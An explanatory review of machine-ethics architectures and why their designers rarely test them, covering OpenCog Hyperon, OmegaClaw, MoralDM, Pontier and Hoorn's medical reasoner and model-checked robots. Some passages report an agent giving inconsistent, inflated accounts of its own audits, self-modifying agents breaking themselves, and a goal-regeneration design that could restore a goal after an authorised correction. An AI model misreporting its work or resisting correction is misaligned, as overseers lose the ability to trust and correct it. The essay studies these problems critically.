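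Goertzel and Pitt recommended that an AGI manage its goals differently from humans, because people often drop goals, pursue several conflicting ones at once, or misjudge what they are pursuing, and people with great power often abuse it. They proposed that an AGI derive its subgoals from a few stable top goals, each embedded in a network of related concepts so that it would be hard to remove. They conceded that a system with explicit goals might still act against them, since other processes also influence its behaviour.

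The proposals for upbringing would suit almost any system that learns, including a neural network with no AtomSpace. Goertzel and Pitt wanted teachers to explain their judgements, follow their own principles in front of the system, and teach sharing before abstract justice. They also wanted people with conflicting values to explore possible futures together in detail, as negotiators had done in South Africa at the end of apartheid, and to use the results to shape an AGI's goals. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that research on the nine ideas could proceed "in large part separately from any particular AGI design".

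### The argument for starting early

Goertzel and Pitt advised developing AGI sooner, while hardware was still slow, because the same ideas advance more slowly on weak computers than on powerful ones. Researchers who started early could study each partial system and revise their ethical theories before the next advance. If they waited, groups with little interest in ethics could use better hardware to rush ahead. Goertzel and Pitt did not expect governments to stop this, because they thought AGI was too hard to define and too profitable to ban.

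Researchers learn things from working systems that they can't learn from theory, as Jones and Wray did when their patrol robot stayed where it was. But an early start helps only if developers use the extra time to work on ethics. An early start also gives everyone else better tools, especially when the code is open. Goertzel and Pitt accepted that a malicious group could copy an open project and build something dangerous.

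Goertzel and Pitt had not yet applied the plan to their own agents, which were characters in a virtual world controlled by OpenCog. The characters' motives came from a psychological theory by Dietrich Dörner. They needed energy, wanted to understand their surroundings and sought company. Goertzel and Pitt said they had not chosen these motives to promote friendliness. They intended human players to teach the characters ethics, but they reported no such lessons.

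### What the project has built

In the 2015 IEET article, Goertzel described OpenCog as "a comprehensive design plus a partial implementation" and said nobody could be certain how well a complete version would work. By 2023, Hyperon had a preliminary MeTTa interpreter and a trial version of a distributed AtomSpace, which the team had tested on five servers with 300 million nodes and links. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that Hyperon still lacked many aspects of intelligence that ordinary one-year-olds have.

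Their ethical plans had also changed. In 2002 Goertzel had expected teachers to build the system's understanding of human happiness from scratch. By 2023 he and his colleagues could get much moral knowledge from language models. They proposed giving Hyperon a "brain lobe", a language model trained to imitate ordinary moral judgements. Hyperon would consult this model before acting and could also make the model's approval a top-level goal. Because people can trick language models, Hyperon would check the answers using probabilistic logic.

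Goertzel and colleagues reported that GPT-4, Llama and other language models were better than most individuals at predicting what highly ethical people would do. This supports using a language model as a source of moral knowledge, but it isn't evidence about Hyperon, which was not included in the tests. As a check on proposed actions, the lobe resembles the Ethical Layer that Vanderelst and Winfield added to their robots, and an engineer could attach it to another architecture. A goal of winning the lobe's approval would affect more of the agent, because it would influence which plans the system looked for.

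*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, 2025), a conference paper from August 2025, presented the Hyperon framework as "A Practical Path to Beneficial AGI and ASI", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. OmegaClaw, the first Hyperon agent that the public could easily talk to, followed in 2026. It combines a language model with an AtomSpace memory and a control program written in MeTTa, and it can change its own code during a conversation.

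Goertzel discussed OmegaClaw's failures with the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate from 2026. OmegaClaw agents sometimes misunderstood what a user wanted and did something else, or changed their own code and stopped working. The team therefore had each agent copy itself and test changes on the copy first. This real safety measure came from experience with a partial system, as Goertzel had recommended. But programmers could use it with any agent that modifies itself, and it protects the agent from a faulty change more directly than it protects people from a harmful one.

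OmegaClaw did not yet have the goal system that Goertzel considers essential for compassion. He expected to add one by the end of the summer and study alignment in the autumn. Shapira asked when his project would start giving up some capability for better alignment, and Goertzel answered that it had not reached that point. A week after a conference that summer, Goertzel announced in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* that his team was also building a system in which groups of agents would improve AGI code. The advice to keep early self-improvement slow and supervised now applied to the project's own work.

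### An agent discusses its own honesty

The most detailed report on ethics in OmegaClaw is an anecdote in Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* about his conversation with an agent named Max Botnick. Goertzel wrote a mathematical paper, with help from several language models, arguing that honesty usually benefits highly intelligent agents. Max objected that an agent can't correct dishonesty it can't detect. It cited its own earlier review of seven beliefs about itself. It had noticed no errors in that review until a colleague of Goertzel's challenged it.

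Goertzel then added a theorem about scheduled audits, which compare an agent's beliefs across different contexts whether or not the agent suspects a problem. θ is the share of hidden contradictions that the audits expose, λ is the penalty for dishonesty, and B is a constant for the burden of honest repairs. The limit on total dishonesty has λθ − B as its denominator, so it is useful only when λθ is greater than B. If the audits expose nothing, θ is zero and no penalty is large enough. If they expose two in seven, the penalty has to be more than 3.5 times B.

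Forced audits are a sensible idea, and they would change the agent's architecture while leaving its values the same. The conversation is weak evidence that they work. Max first wrote that the colleague had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, and later that the colleague had caught two. Goertzel called the paper a "random AI-gen quickie". In his subtitle, Goertzel says that the agent "Reprogrammed Itself Accordingly", but when he asked Max about it days later, Max replied that it had built the audit components and was not yet running them in its continuous loop. An agent's fluent account of its own honesty also needs outside checking. Goertzel recalled that many people had believed Sophia, a humanoid robot he worked on, was as human as she looked, no matter how often he explained that she was not.

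Goertzel's discussions of ethics from 2002, 2012, 2015, 2023 and 2026 report no experiment that scored the moral choices of a Novamente, OpenCog or Hyperon agent. Of the four claims, they offer detailed support for the one about representation and almost none for the one about performance.

### Goals that grow back

In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel also proposes a test that his team could run on existing agents. The tester deletes the statement of a goal from an agent's memory and watches what happens. If the goal exists only as a line in a prompt, it is gone. Goertzel says the agent possesses the goal if its memories, habits and reasoning rebuild it and the rebuilt goal controls behaviour again.

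Researchers run the test on copies of an agent in a sandbox. They delete the statement of a goal, erase some of the memories that support it, or cut its links to action. They then measure how long the goal takes to recover from different amounts of damage. "Regenerative depth" is Goertzel's term for the amount of damage a goal can survive. Researchers can estimate this depth from some kinds of damage and check whether the estimate predicts recovery from other kinds.

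The same measurements would show whether many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent's distance from its goal starts at zero, each self-modification adds 2 units, and repair halves the distance before the next one. After successive changes the distance is 2, 3, 3.5 and so on, never exceeding 4. If repair removed only 1 unit each time, the distance would grow without limit, even though each change still added only 2 units. Goertzel concludes that an agent that hasn't recovered from its last change should refuse a new one, even if it could otherwise accept it.

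This is a clear, measurable prediction about an architecture, which is rare among proposals for ethical agents. However, it concerns only whether a goal lasts, and a bad goal could last just as well. A reader pointed out below the article that an agent might treat a justified correction as damage and restore the old goal. For example, a nurse might delete the care robot's learned goal of getting every tablet swallowed because the robot has been bullying the man. A robot with great regenerative depth would restore the goal and be pressing him to take his tablet again the next evening.

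Goertzel wrote that the experiments would follow soon. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Does intelligence lead to compassion?

Goertzel's more hopeful answer to the problem of bad goals is that a superintelligence may tend towards compassion. In the 2023 paper he wrote that he suspected self-modifying systems would tend towards compassionate values, if they tend towards any particular set, but he acknowledged that this was intuition. In the debate with Shapira he argued that cooperation solves more problems than conflict, so networks of superintelligences would probably work well together.

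Shapira replied with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goals. Goertzel called the thesis "very dishonest and misleading". He granted that such combinations are probably possible in principle, but thought the important question is which ones are likely in practice. In his view, goals are interwoven with the rest of a mind, and people will raise an AGI, much as he raised his children, rather than pick one at random from all possible minds.

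Shapira accepted that the important question is which systems people will actually build, but he and Goertzel still disagreed about how hard it is to build a caring one. Goertzel thought it no harder than other major engineering projects, provided that developers choose the right architecture, make compassion a top-level goal and give the system useful work as it matures. Shapira answered that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is innate. This is a serious weakness in the comparison between raising a child and developing an AGI, because an AGI developer would have to design the capacity for empathy, which parents don't have to do.

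Goertzel's conclusions also support part of Shapira's case. He said he had found a mathematical argument that a superintelligence that is already compassionate and has the right design would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He had also tried to show that a nasty one would become kind, but had not "quite managed to yet". He could not prove that goals would remain stable in a system of roughly human intelligence, and he considered the period between that stage and superintelligence the most dangerous. On cooperation, he agreed that a network of selfish AIs might not help people much.

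So even on Goertzel's view, someone has to build compassion into the system early, while it is too weak for his stability argument to apply. He hopes greater intelligence would correct a bad start, and he may be right, but he has no proof or experiment to support this.

### What today's systems could show

Researchers could test several of these ideas without a finished AGI. They could teach one OmegaClaw agent to respect refusals and another to get every dose taken, delete both goals, and compare how quickly the goals return. If both recover equally well, the architecture preserves goals regardless of their merit. In a further trial, an authorised person could correct the second agent to see whether it accepts the correction.

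Researchers could test the audits just as easily by planting contradictory beliefs in an agent's memory and counting how many it finds with the audits on and off. To test the moral "brain lobe", they could connect the same language model to OmegaClaw and to a simpler agent with an ordinary database, then give both agents unfamiliar cases of refused treatment. If OmegaClaw did better, that would be the first evidence that the AtomSpace and its reasoning methods improve moral choices.

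Researchers can learn much less from partial systems about communities of superintelligent machines, or about whether such machines would become kinder as they grew more capable. Even if an OmegaClaw agent passed all of these trials, it would have done so at a level of ability where, as Goertzel told Shapira, it is not smart enough to be dangerous except by helping people do foolish things.

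## How much evidence has the field produced, and which designs were measured?

The designers of LIDA and OpenCog described moral agents in detail but published no scores for an agent's moral choices. Surveys of machine ethics show how common this omission is. *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, by Suzanne Tolmeijer and four colleagues, is especially useful because it classifies the evidence for each system separately. A later review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), called it the only systematic review in the field. Krah and Tröschel (2026) have since published an updated survey of implementations, *Trends and challenges in machine ethics*.

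### Counting the evidence

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, then looked through related work and other papers by the same first authors. They selected 49 papers describing 48 machines. A paper could qualify by describing a system in enough detail for somebody to build it, even if it did not report a working one. They left out purely theoretical papers, theses and whole books. When an author had published several papers on similar systems, they kept only the most comprehensive one.

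They then recorded how the designers of each system had evaluated it. Adding up their classifications gives these totals:

| Evaluation | What the designers did | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Compared the system's output with the judgements of experts or ordinary people, or with laws | 15 |
| Proof | Showed by logic, or with a program that checks every possible run, that the system meets a specification | 9 |
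| Test and proof | Both of these | 1 |
| Informal | Worked through example scenarios, or reported that the results looked reasonable | 14 |
| None | Nothing that the surveyors could identify | 11 |

There are 50 entries because one paper describes two systems. Tolmeijer and colleagues wrote that over half of the authors gave no evaluation or only an informal one, but classified exactly half of the entries (25 of 50) that way.

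At least one of those classifications looks wrong. The survey lists the CareBot chapter as a test against laws, but the chapter only proposed such tests, and Hajdas found no evaluation in it. Hajdas's reading is the better one, and it would raise the survey's count of works without an evaluation to 26 out of 50. The survey also lists no evaluation for the 2010 LIDA paper or for the Soar agent that handles food orders, which fits what those papers report.

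Other errors may remain. Tolmeijer and colleagues sent a draft to 45 researchers behind the systems and received 18 replies. In 12 of the replies, researchers suggested changes or extra citations, mostly minor, and Tolmeijer and colleagues changed six details about four papers. The categories are also broad. "Laws" covers both a control system for automated cars, which must obey real traffic law, and robots that follow Asimov's fictional laws.

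Even the tested systems are hard to check independently, because the papers rarely include implementation details or code. Only 27% of the systems processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person had to prepare each case by hand, so a test can't show whether the system would have identified the relevant facts itself.

In the more recent *Computational Machine Ethics* (2025), Zhong, Song and colleagues found that nearly half of the papers they examined on top-down systems, in which designers write the rules or principles, had no evaluation. Most papers on bottom-up systems, which learn from examples, had one. These findings don't show whether the field has improved since 2020, because Zhong and colleagues chose papers to represent the range of work rather than to cover all of it, and they didn't count a walk through example scenarios as an evaluation.

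They also found that many researchers invent their own criteria for success, so the results of different studies are hard to compare. Some measure only how quickly a program reaches a decision. Speed matters when a robot has to act while a patient is choking, but it doesn't show whether the decision is good.

Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan describe several shared test sets in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, including a crowd-sourced collection of dilemmas, a set of cases about an eldercare robot, fifteen text-based adventure games with moral annotations, and a simulated energy grid whose users have to share electricity fairly. They knew of nobody outside the development teams who was using these sets. Language models have a more widely used test set. Zhong and colleagues point to the ETHICS dataset, a collection of everyday scenarios with clear moral answers, which the developers of Delphi and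 a separate team evaluating ChatGPT both used. But ETHICS tests a system's answers about written scenarios, not an agent's behavior in a room with a patient.

### Nine cognitive architectures

Hajdas's bachelor's thesis is narrower, covering nine studies that each used a different cognitive architecture. Its tables bring together otherwise scattered work. Three studies model how people make moral judgements, and six try to build artificial moral agents. None used a shared benchmark.

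In most of the six studies of artificial agents, success meant that the agent did what its designers had set it up to do. For instance, one robot enforces social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic by going into rooms and photographing the people there. It counted as ethically successful if it refused to take a picture in a washroom. Another agent carries a green key back to its base and has to avoid picking up a yellow one, which its designers had defined as immoral. These demonstrations support the representation claim, since they show a stored norm changing what an agent does. They provide little evidence about performance, because the designers chose the norm, the situation and the right answer together.

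Hajdas found a dedicated validation in only one of the six studies. In that study, Augello, Città and colleagues built a storytelling agent on ACT-R, a popular cognitive architecture. The agent appeared as an animated character and talked with people about matters such as wearing masks during the pandemic. It chose its replies from a fixed set, following a version of Aristotle's virtue ethics that emphasised open-mindedness. If someone said an allergy made it hard to wear a mask, the agent stopped insisting that they wear one.

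Sixty-four people talked with the agent and filled in questionnaires about how ethical, persuasive and engaging it was. According to Hajdas, the researchers concluded that adding virtue ethics made users more inclined to reconsider their earlier beliefs. Some users noticed that the agent's storytelling style did not fit its moral stance. The researchers considered their sample too small to generalise from.

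One strength of the study is that it asked people outside the design team. However, the questionnaires measured what users thought of the agent, and a skilled manipulator can also seem ethical and change people's minds. The results therefore support only a limited performance claim, that the agent comes across well in a short conversation, and not an attribution claim. The researchers also reached no firm conclusion about whether ACT-R was a good framework for the purpose.

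Hajdas found that only one artificial agent had a dedicated validation, which is true of these nine studies but not of the whole field. The review leaves out Jones and Wray's measurements of their warehouse patrol in Soar, perhaps because the paper's title mentions constraints, not ethics. It also leaves out MoralDM, a program that its designers tested against human choices in 2008.

### MoralDM and the food convoy

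In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) present MoralDM, a model of how people make moral decisions. They designed it to reproduce a pattern that psychologists had found in people's answers to dilemmas. In one dilemma, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to divert the convoy.

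Psychologists explain such answers by sacred values, which people refuse to trade against other goods. When a sacred value such as human life is at stake, people pay less attention to the numbers and prefer not to act. MoralDM imitates this in several steps:

1. A language program turns a simplified English version of the dilemma into logical statements, with some human help.
2. MoralDM adds up the good and bad results of each option. Diverting the convoy scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, and leaving it alone scores −900.
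3. It looks for sacred values. If it finds one, it becomes less sensitive to the difference between the scores.
4. A set of rules then suggests a choice. With no sacred value at stake, the rules pick the higher score. They do the same if there is a sacred value but the scores still count as far apart. If the scores count as close, the rules pick the option that doesn't violate the sacred value.
5. Meanwhile, an analogy module compares the dilemma with earlier ones that MoralDM has solved, and suggests the matching answer.

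If the rules and the analogy module give different answers, MoralDM uses the answer from the rules. If only one of them produces an answer, MoralDM uses that one. In the convoy case, its answer is to leave the convoy alone, which most participants also chose.

The published formula doesn't produce that result. It treats two scores A and B as close if

|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|),

where k lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when a sacred value is involved. Dehghani and colleagues set k to 1 for the convoy and report that the scores 900 and −900 count as close. But the difference between them is 1,800, and the right-hand side of the formula is at most 900. The program must have used a somewhat different rule, and a reader would need the code to find out which.

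In the first experiment, Dehghani and colleagues gave MoralDM eight dilemmas from two psychological studies and compared its choices with those the participants had favoured. It matched all eight, which a program that guessed would do only once in 256 attempts. But guessing is a weak baseline here, because people had preferred the option with the worse total outcome in every dilemma. A program that always picked that option would also have matched all eight.

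The second experiment used twelve dilemmas from one of the same two studies. The language program couldn't translate eight of them, so the researchers encoded those by hand. Someone who writes the logical statements by hand can unintentionally write them in a way that leads to the expected answer. Dehghani and colleagues had introduced the language program partly to reduce this risk.

MoralDM matched people's choices in 11 of the 12 cases. The rules alone would have matched 8, and the analogy module alone 11. The rules failed in four cases, including one about Israeli settlements, where the program lacked the information that many Israelis regard the land as sacred. The analogy module got some of these cases right by comparing them with others, such as one about saving a nature reserve.

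These separate scores amount to a small ablation, which is rare in this field. Analogy helped on dilemmas for which nobody had written a suitable rule. The rules added nothing in the second experiment, but in the first they got three dilemmas right that the analogy module failed on. The module failed on the first dilemma because it had no earlier cases to compare it with.

A third experiment tested whether MoralDM improves with experience. The researchers took the eight solved dilemmas from the first experiment, formed 254 different collections of one to seven dilemmas, and tested the analogy module on the dilemmas left out of each collection. With larger collections, the module gave more correct answers and left fewer dilemmas unanswered. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but the change was not statistically significant. This is modest evidence for persistence, because the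 module handled dilemmas that were not in its memory. But those dilemmas came from the same small set of laboratory problems, and a care robot would have to deal with people and situations that psychologists had not described for it.

MoralDM's matches with people's answers are evidence of good behaviour only to the extent that those answers are right. A utilitarian would count its perfect score in the first experiment as eight mistakes. Dehghani and colleagues wanted to model human decisions, so human answers were the correct standard for their purpose. For a designer who wants an agent to act well, agreement with the majority supports the performance claim only where there is good reason to trust the majority.

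### Two explanations within Clarion

Bretz and Sun also compared a program with human data, but they tested two explanations against each other. They used Clarion, a cognitive architecture that gives motivation a large role in behaviour. According to Hajdas, their simulated agents rated how acceptable it would be to kill one person in versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless somebody intervenes. One version involves pushing a person onto the tracks, and another involves pressing a button that drops the person there.

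In the first model, emotion and reason compete. Emotion quickly produces a judgement based on duty, while reason works out the consequences more slowly. The second model does not separate the two so sharply. It explains the judgements by people's motives, which affect both automatic and deliberate thinking. Bretz and Sun compared the models' ratings and response speeds with those of human participants. The competition model reproduced part of the human pattern but failed on dilemmas without personal contact. The motivation model reproduced all the major features of the data.

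This is a better test than most because it gave a rival explanation the same task. The result is evidence that motives help explain how people judge trolley cases. But both models ran in Clarion and one didn't fit, so the architecture alone does not produce human-like judgements. Even a perfect fit would not show that an agent with these motives behaves well, because the agent would reproduce people's biases along with their good sense. Bretz and Sun proposed studying everyday moral situations and the influence of culture next.

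Another study that Hajdas reviewed shows that human-like behaviour can be far from good. In Samsonovich's eBICA, an architecture built around emotions, simulated agents can hit, yield to, greet or ignore one another. Their "moral schemas" correct behaviour that departs from what an agent regards as normal. Samsonovich compared groups of virtual agents with groups that also included people, and concluded that the schemas can reproduce human social behaviour such as maintaining a hierarchy, which few people would want a care robot to learn.

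### A medical reasoner and its experts

Comparing a system with experts is one way to avoid copying ordinary people's mistakes. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, did this for cases where a patient refuses treatment, as in the example of the care robot and the heart tablet. Their program decides whether a health worker should accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

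It scores each option by how well it serves three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm (non-maleficence) and doing good (beneficence). The score is

M = 1 × autonomy + 0.74 × avoiding harm + 0.52 × doing good,

where each duty gets a value from −1 to 1 depending on how far the option serves or violates it. If an option serves autonomy to the full value of 1, the program adds 2 points. Pontier and Hoorn included this bonus so that nobody would question a fully autonomous decision.

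Pontier and Hoorn took their cases from the ethicists Buchanan and Brock, who had analysed such refusals in 1989. The scores below are calculated from the published weights and values, and a few differ by some hundredths from those they printed.

| Refusal | Try again | Accept | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, refused out of irrational fear | 0.76 | −0.76 | Try again |
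| Life-saving antibiotic, refused for long-held religious reasons | 0.76 | 1.74 | Accept |
| Antibiotic against mild complications, refused for religious reasons | 0.13 | 2.37 | Accept |
| Drug that only eases symptoms, refused because of false rumours | −0.24 | 0.24 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, refused by a patient who denies having cancer | 0.13 | −0.13 | Try again |
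| Simple surgery to remove a facial growth, refused by a patient resigned to being an outcast | 0.02 | −0.02 | Try again |

The program agrees with the experts in all six cases. As Pontier and Hoorn pointed out, it agrees in the second case only because of the bonus. Without the bonus, accepting the religious patient's refusal of the antibiotic would score −0.26, and the program would keep pressing the patient to take it.

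No choice of weights could have replaced the bonus. Suppose autonomy has a weight of 1, and avoiding harm and doing good have a combined weight of s. In the cancer case, trying again scores −0.5 + 0.5s and accepting scores 0.5 − 0.5s, so the experts' answer, trying again, requires s to be greater than 1. In the religious patient's case, trying again scores −0.5 + s and accepting scores 1 − s before the bonus, so the experts' answer, accepting, requires s to be less than 0.75. No weighted sum alone can meet both conditions, so the experts don't simply trade a competent patient's wishes against his health.

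It also means the input largely determines the answer. Suppose the care robot rates the man's refusal of his heart tablet as fully autonomous, and the other values are the same as for the religious patient. Accepting the refusal then scores 1.74, and the robot leaves him alone. If it rates his autonomy at 0.99, the bonus no longer applies, accepting scores −0.27, and the robot tries again. The moral question is now whether his autonomy should be rated 1 or 0.99, and the program provides no way to determine that.

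In the test, both the values describing each case and the correct answers came from Buchanan and Brock's analysis. Pontier and Hoorn gave reasons for ranking autonomy first and avoiding harm second, but those reasons don't determine the exact weights. In the case of the facial growth, the program's answer would have differed from Buchanan and Brock's if the weight for doing good had been 0.49 instead of 0.52.

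The study supports the representation claim well, since anyone can see how each duty affects the decision. It weakly supports a performance claim about patients who refuse treatment, because the cases are few and the program didn't interpret them. It doesn't support an attribution claim. Pontier and Hoorn designed the reasoner to connect to Silicon Coppélia, a model of emotional intelligence, but a spreadsheet with the same weights and bonus would give the same six answers.

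Truth-Teller, an older program that Ashley and McLaren developed in the 1990s, had a more independent test. It compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and lists reasons on each side. Zhong and colleagues report that professional ethicists rated its comparisons alongside ones written by students, which served as a human baseline, and that it did moderately well. Truth-Teller leaves the decision to a person, so the test measured only how well it identifies relevant reasons.

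### What a proof can establish

A designer can also try to prove that a system always follows a specification. In 2014 Winfield and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot that was supposed to stop humans, represented by other robots, from falling into a virtual hole. The robot chose among possible actions by predicting their results. A year later, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt this kind of decision process in a form they could examine with a model checker, a program that searches every possible run of a modelled system for one that breaks a stated rule.

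They proved, for example, that the robot never chooses an action that it expects to end with the human in the hole unless it expects every other action to end that way too. The proof covers every run that the model allows, not only the runs that somebody tested. This kind of proof is probably the best evidence available for a safety rule that engineers can state exactly.

But the rule applies only to what the robot expects to happen. Suppose the care robot has passed the same kind of check, and the man hides his tablet under his tongue. If the robot wrongly predicts that he will be fine and leaves the room, it hasn't broken the rule, even though he has missed his dose. Zhong and colleagues add that a program can pass such a check and still go wrong in the lower-level part that controls movement.

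Someone also has to choose the rule. Dennis and others later built ETHAN, a system for aircraft that face conflicting air navigation regulations, and again used a model checker. Tolmeijer and colleagues list its principles in order of priority: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, and do not damage property. When ETHAN can't respect them all, it picks the plan with the smallest violation. A proof can establish that ETHAN keeps to this order, but not that an aircraft should protect itself before somebody's house.

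A proof supports the performance claim only if the specification is good and the model is accurate. It can support persistence for every situation in the model, but not for situations the designers left out.

### Agents that have to act

Judging a described case and acting well are different abilities. Dennis and colleagues distinguish moral judgement, assessment and choice, and complain that researchers rarely specify which of these their tests measure. To find out whether an agent acts on its judgements, researchers have to put it in an environment and record what it does.

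Winfield and colleagues tested their wheeled robot before anyone checked its logic. In the baseline condition, the robot only had to keep itself out of a hole. They then added a stand-in for a human, which the robot was supposed to rescue by blocking its path. Finally, they added a second stand-in, so the robot had to try to protect both. Vanderelst and Winfield later tested humanoid robots in situations where a human's safety, the human's orders and the robot's own safety could conflict, and the robot followed Asimov's laws.

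Experiments in which robots had to carry out their decisions can reveal a bad prediction or a slow response that a written dilemma would not. They directly support a performance claim, but the support is narrow because only a few things could happen in the test setting and the researchers had already marked some places as dangerous.

Plebe's MONE, which models the brain areas involved in moral emotions, is the only one of the nine systems in Hajdas's review whose moral framework changed with experience. The agent sees apples, some of which belong to others, and can eat them or leave them alone. It learns something like guilt from the reactions of its group. Plebe ran three successive simulations, adding conditions such as hunger, and counted how often the agent ate an apple that wasn't its own, which it learned to do less often.

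This goes further than demonstrating a stored rule, because Plebe measured a change in behaviour and nobody had written the rule against stealing into the agent. But stealing was the only wrong the agent could learn about, and it learned from the reactions of its group. If the group had punished it for sharing apples, the same mechanism would presumably have taught it to associate guilt with sharing. Plebe could test this by reversing the reactions and keeping the rest of the model unchanged.

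## Why are these proposals so rarely tested?

To test an ethical architecture, a group has to finish the agent, prepare test cases, decide what counts as a good answer, and find people and money. There is good evidence that the technical steps hold tests back. The evidence about measurement is mixed, and the evidence about publishing and money is mostly indirect.

### Unfinished agents and hand-made cases

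The designers themselves report that parts of their agents don't exist, which makes this the best-supported explanation for why the proposals are so rarely tested. LIDA had no working feelings or deliberation, and OmegaClaw still lacked its goal system in 2026. Nobody can measure how well LIDA weighs a patient's wishes against his health if LIDA cannot deliberate.

But a missing part rules out only the tests that need it. Jones and Wray learned a good deal from a robot that followed a single rule of courtesy. Someone could study LIDA's timer in the same way, without vision, language or real feelings. A short program could simulate the contest between the urge to copy Photoshop and the objection about stealing. It could run thousands of trials with different starting strengths for each, and count how often the employee copies the software only because the timer has become too short. The count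 would show how much that flaw matters, though not how a complete LIDA agent behaves.

Preparing test cases by hand also takes a lot of time, and about three in four of the systems in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* require it. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that 36% of the machines took their input as logical statements and 21% as numbers. For the care robot, a researcher would have to write down the man's refusal, his confusion and the danger of a missed dose in the exact form the program requires. If each case took an hour, and a second person repeated the work as a check, 200 cases would take 400 hours. This probably helps explain why tests like Pontier and Hoorn's have so few cases.

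Hajdas adds that cognitive architectures take a long time to learn and are hard to connect to other software. That may be why many researchers simply forbid an agent from taking certain actions, which is easier to program than richer moral reasoning.

Large designs are also harder to test, because a designer can blame a bad result on almost any part. Suppose the care robot has to recognise the refusal, recall the man's history, find the relevant rule, weigh the options and speak. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five work in only about 77% of cases (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The robot would then mishandle nearly a quarter of refusals even if its moral rules were perfect. If a defender blamed the microphone and a critic blamed the rules, nobody could tell from the score alone who was right.

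Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the robot a correct description of the refusal and then testing one part at a time. That takes extra work, and designers have little reason to run a test whose result they can't interpret. This explanation is an inference, because researchers have tested so few complete agents that there are hardly any failures to argue about.

### Disagreement about the right answer

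Tolmeijer and colleagues explain that moral machines are harder to evaluate than image classifiers, because people can usually agree on whether a photograph shows a giraffe. Philosophers dispute whether objective moral values exist, and those who believe in them admit that they are hard to identify. Evaluators could instead use majority opinion, expert judgment or the law as a standard, but each has a weakness. Majorities once accepted slavery, and experts in ethics disagree about fundamental questions. The law doesn't cover most everyday conduct, so a robot could repeatedly lie to its patient without breaking it.

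However, Tolmeijer and colleagues warn against exaggerating the disagreement, because experts and the public agree about good behaviour in many ordinary situations. Nurses may disagree about whether the care robot should call somebody after one refusal, but hardly any would let it force the tablet into the man's mouth. Disagreement can therefore explain why designers avoid testing their agents on hard dilemmas, but not why they skip the easy cases.

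A test of attribution needs even less agreement, because the result is informative whichever rule is right. Two groups that disagree about whether health or autonomy matters more can still give a Soar agent and a plain script the same rule and compare how often each follows it when the man refuses in an unusual way.

*EEFA* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating the ethics of AI agents, rejects the objection that ethics is too subjective to measure. It divides each ethical dimension into three to five specific criteria, which raters score on a three-point scale. It argues that reliable measurement depends on a well-specified rubric, whatever the subject. A clear rubric can help raters agree, but they could agree just as well when using a rubric that rewards politeness and overlooks deception.

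*EEFA* also attributes the neglect of ethics in agent benchmarks to their developers' priorities. It suggests that agents fall short ethically because nobody presses developers to evaluate them, not because better behaviour is technically infeasible. This is still a hypothesis, and the framework has not yet been empirically validated.

If researchers shared test tasks, many groups could use the right answers that one group had carefully worked out. In 2020 Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks for machine ethics and few data sets. Part of the reason may be that almost three-quarters of the systems they surveyed were not designed for a particular domain. Someone designing a medication robot can ask nurses which refusals are typical and how to respond well to them, but there is no obvious group to ask about an ethical agent meant for every purpose. Tolmeijer and colleagues considered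 collecting such tasks and answers just as important as building the machines.

The shortage is less severe now. *MoralityGym* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that make a series of decisions. *ABHBench* (2026) tests how foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, make moral decisions when they have to act for themselves. It builds on research that uses games as "moral laboratories", in which choices have consequences. Somebody would have to connect a LIDA or Soar agent to the test environment before it could take such a test. Even when tasks are available, people may not use them. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan knew of no outside users for the test sets they described.

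### Whitley's account of scientific fields

In 1984 the British sociologist Richard Whitley proposed comparing scientific fields by how uncertain researchers are about their work and how much they depend on one another. He divided each feature into two, and Tolmeijer and colleagues used the resulting four dimensions to describe machine ethics. The definitions below follow the summary of Whitley's work in *Scientific fields as epistemic regimes* (Gläser, Laudel and colleagues, 2018).

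| Dimension | What it means | Tolmeijer and colleagues' rating and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical task uncertainty | How ambiguous results are, and how far methods depend on personal skill | High: methods vary, and so do interpretations of results |
| Strategic task uncertainty | How unsure researchers are about which problems matter and how to approach them | High: some work on theory and others on implementation, and they favour different ethical theories |
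| Strategic dependence | How far researchers must persuade colleagues that their problem and approach are important | High: with so much disagreement, researchers rely on peers for validation and reputation |
| Functional dependence | How far researchers need other specialists' results, ideas and procedures | Medium: nobody needs expensive equipment, but researchers rely on others' results and acceptance |

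These ratings suggest a reason for the missing tests. If researchers can't agree on which problems matter or how to read a result, a good test may win little recognition outside the group that already accepts its assumptions. Researchers may then gain more by persuading like-minded colleagues that an approach is promising than by testing it.

In their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues suggested that machine ethics could be what Whitley called a "polycentric oligarchy", a field in which scholars form separate clusters. Scholars within each cluster confirm one another's assumptions and communicate little with clusters that hold very different views. Tolmeijer and colleagues named three possible clusters: one studies norms in groups of software agents, another translates ethical theories into logic, and the third uses modern machine learning.

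According to the survey, logicians often regard a proof as part of building a program and not as an evaluation, and some don't even mention that they used a model checker. So researchers can meet their own cluster's standard and still look careless to everyone else. Some of the systems that the survey lists without an evaluation may have been checked more than their papers report.

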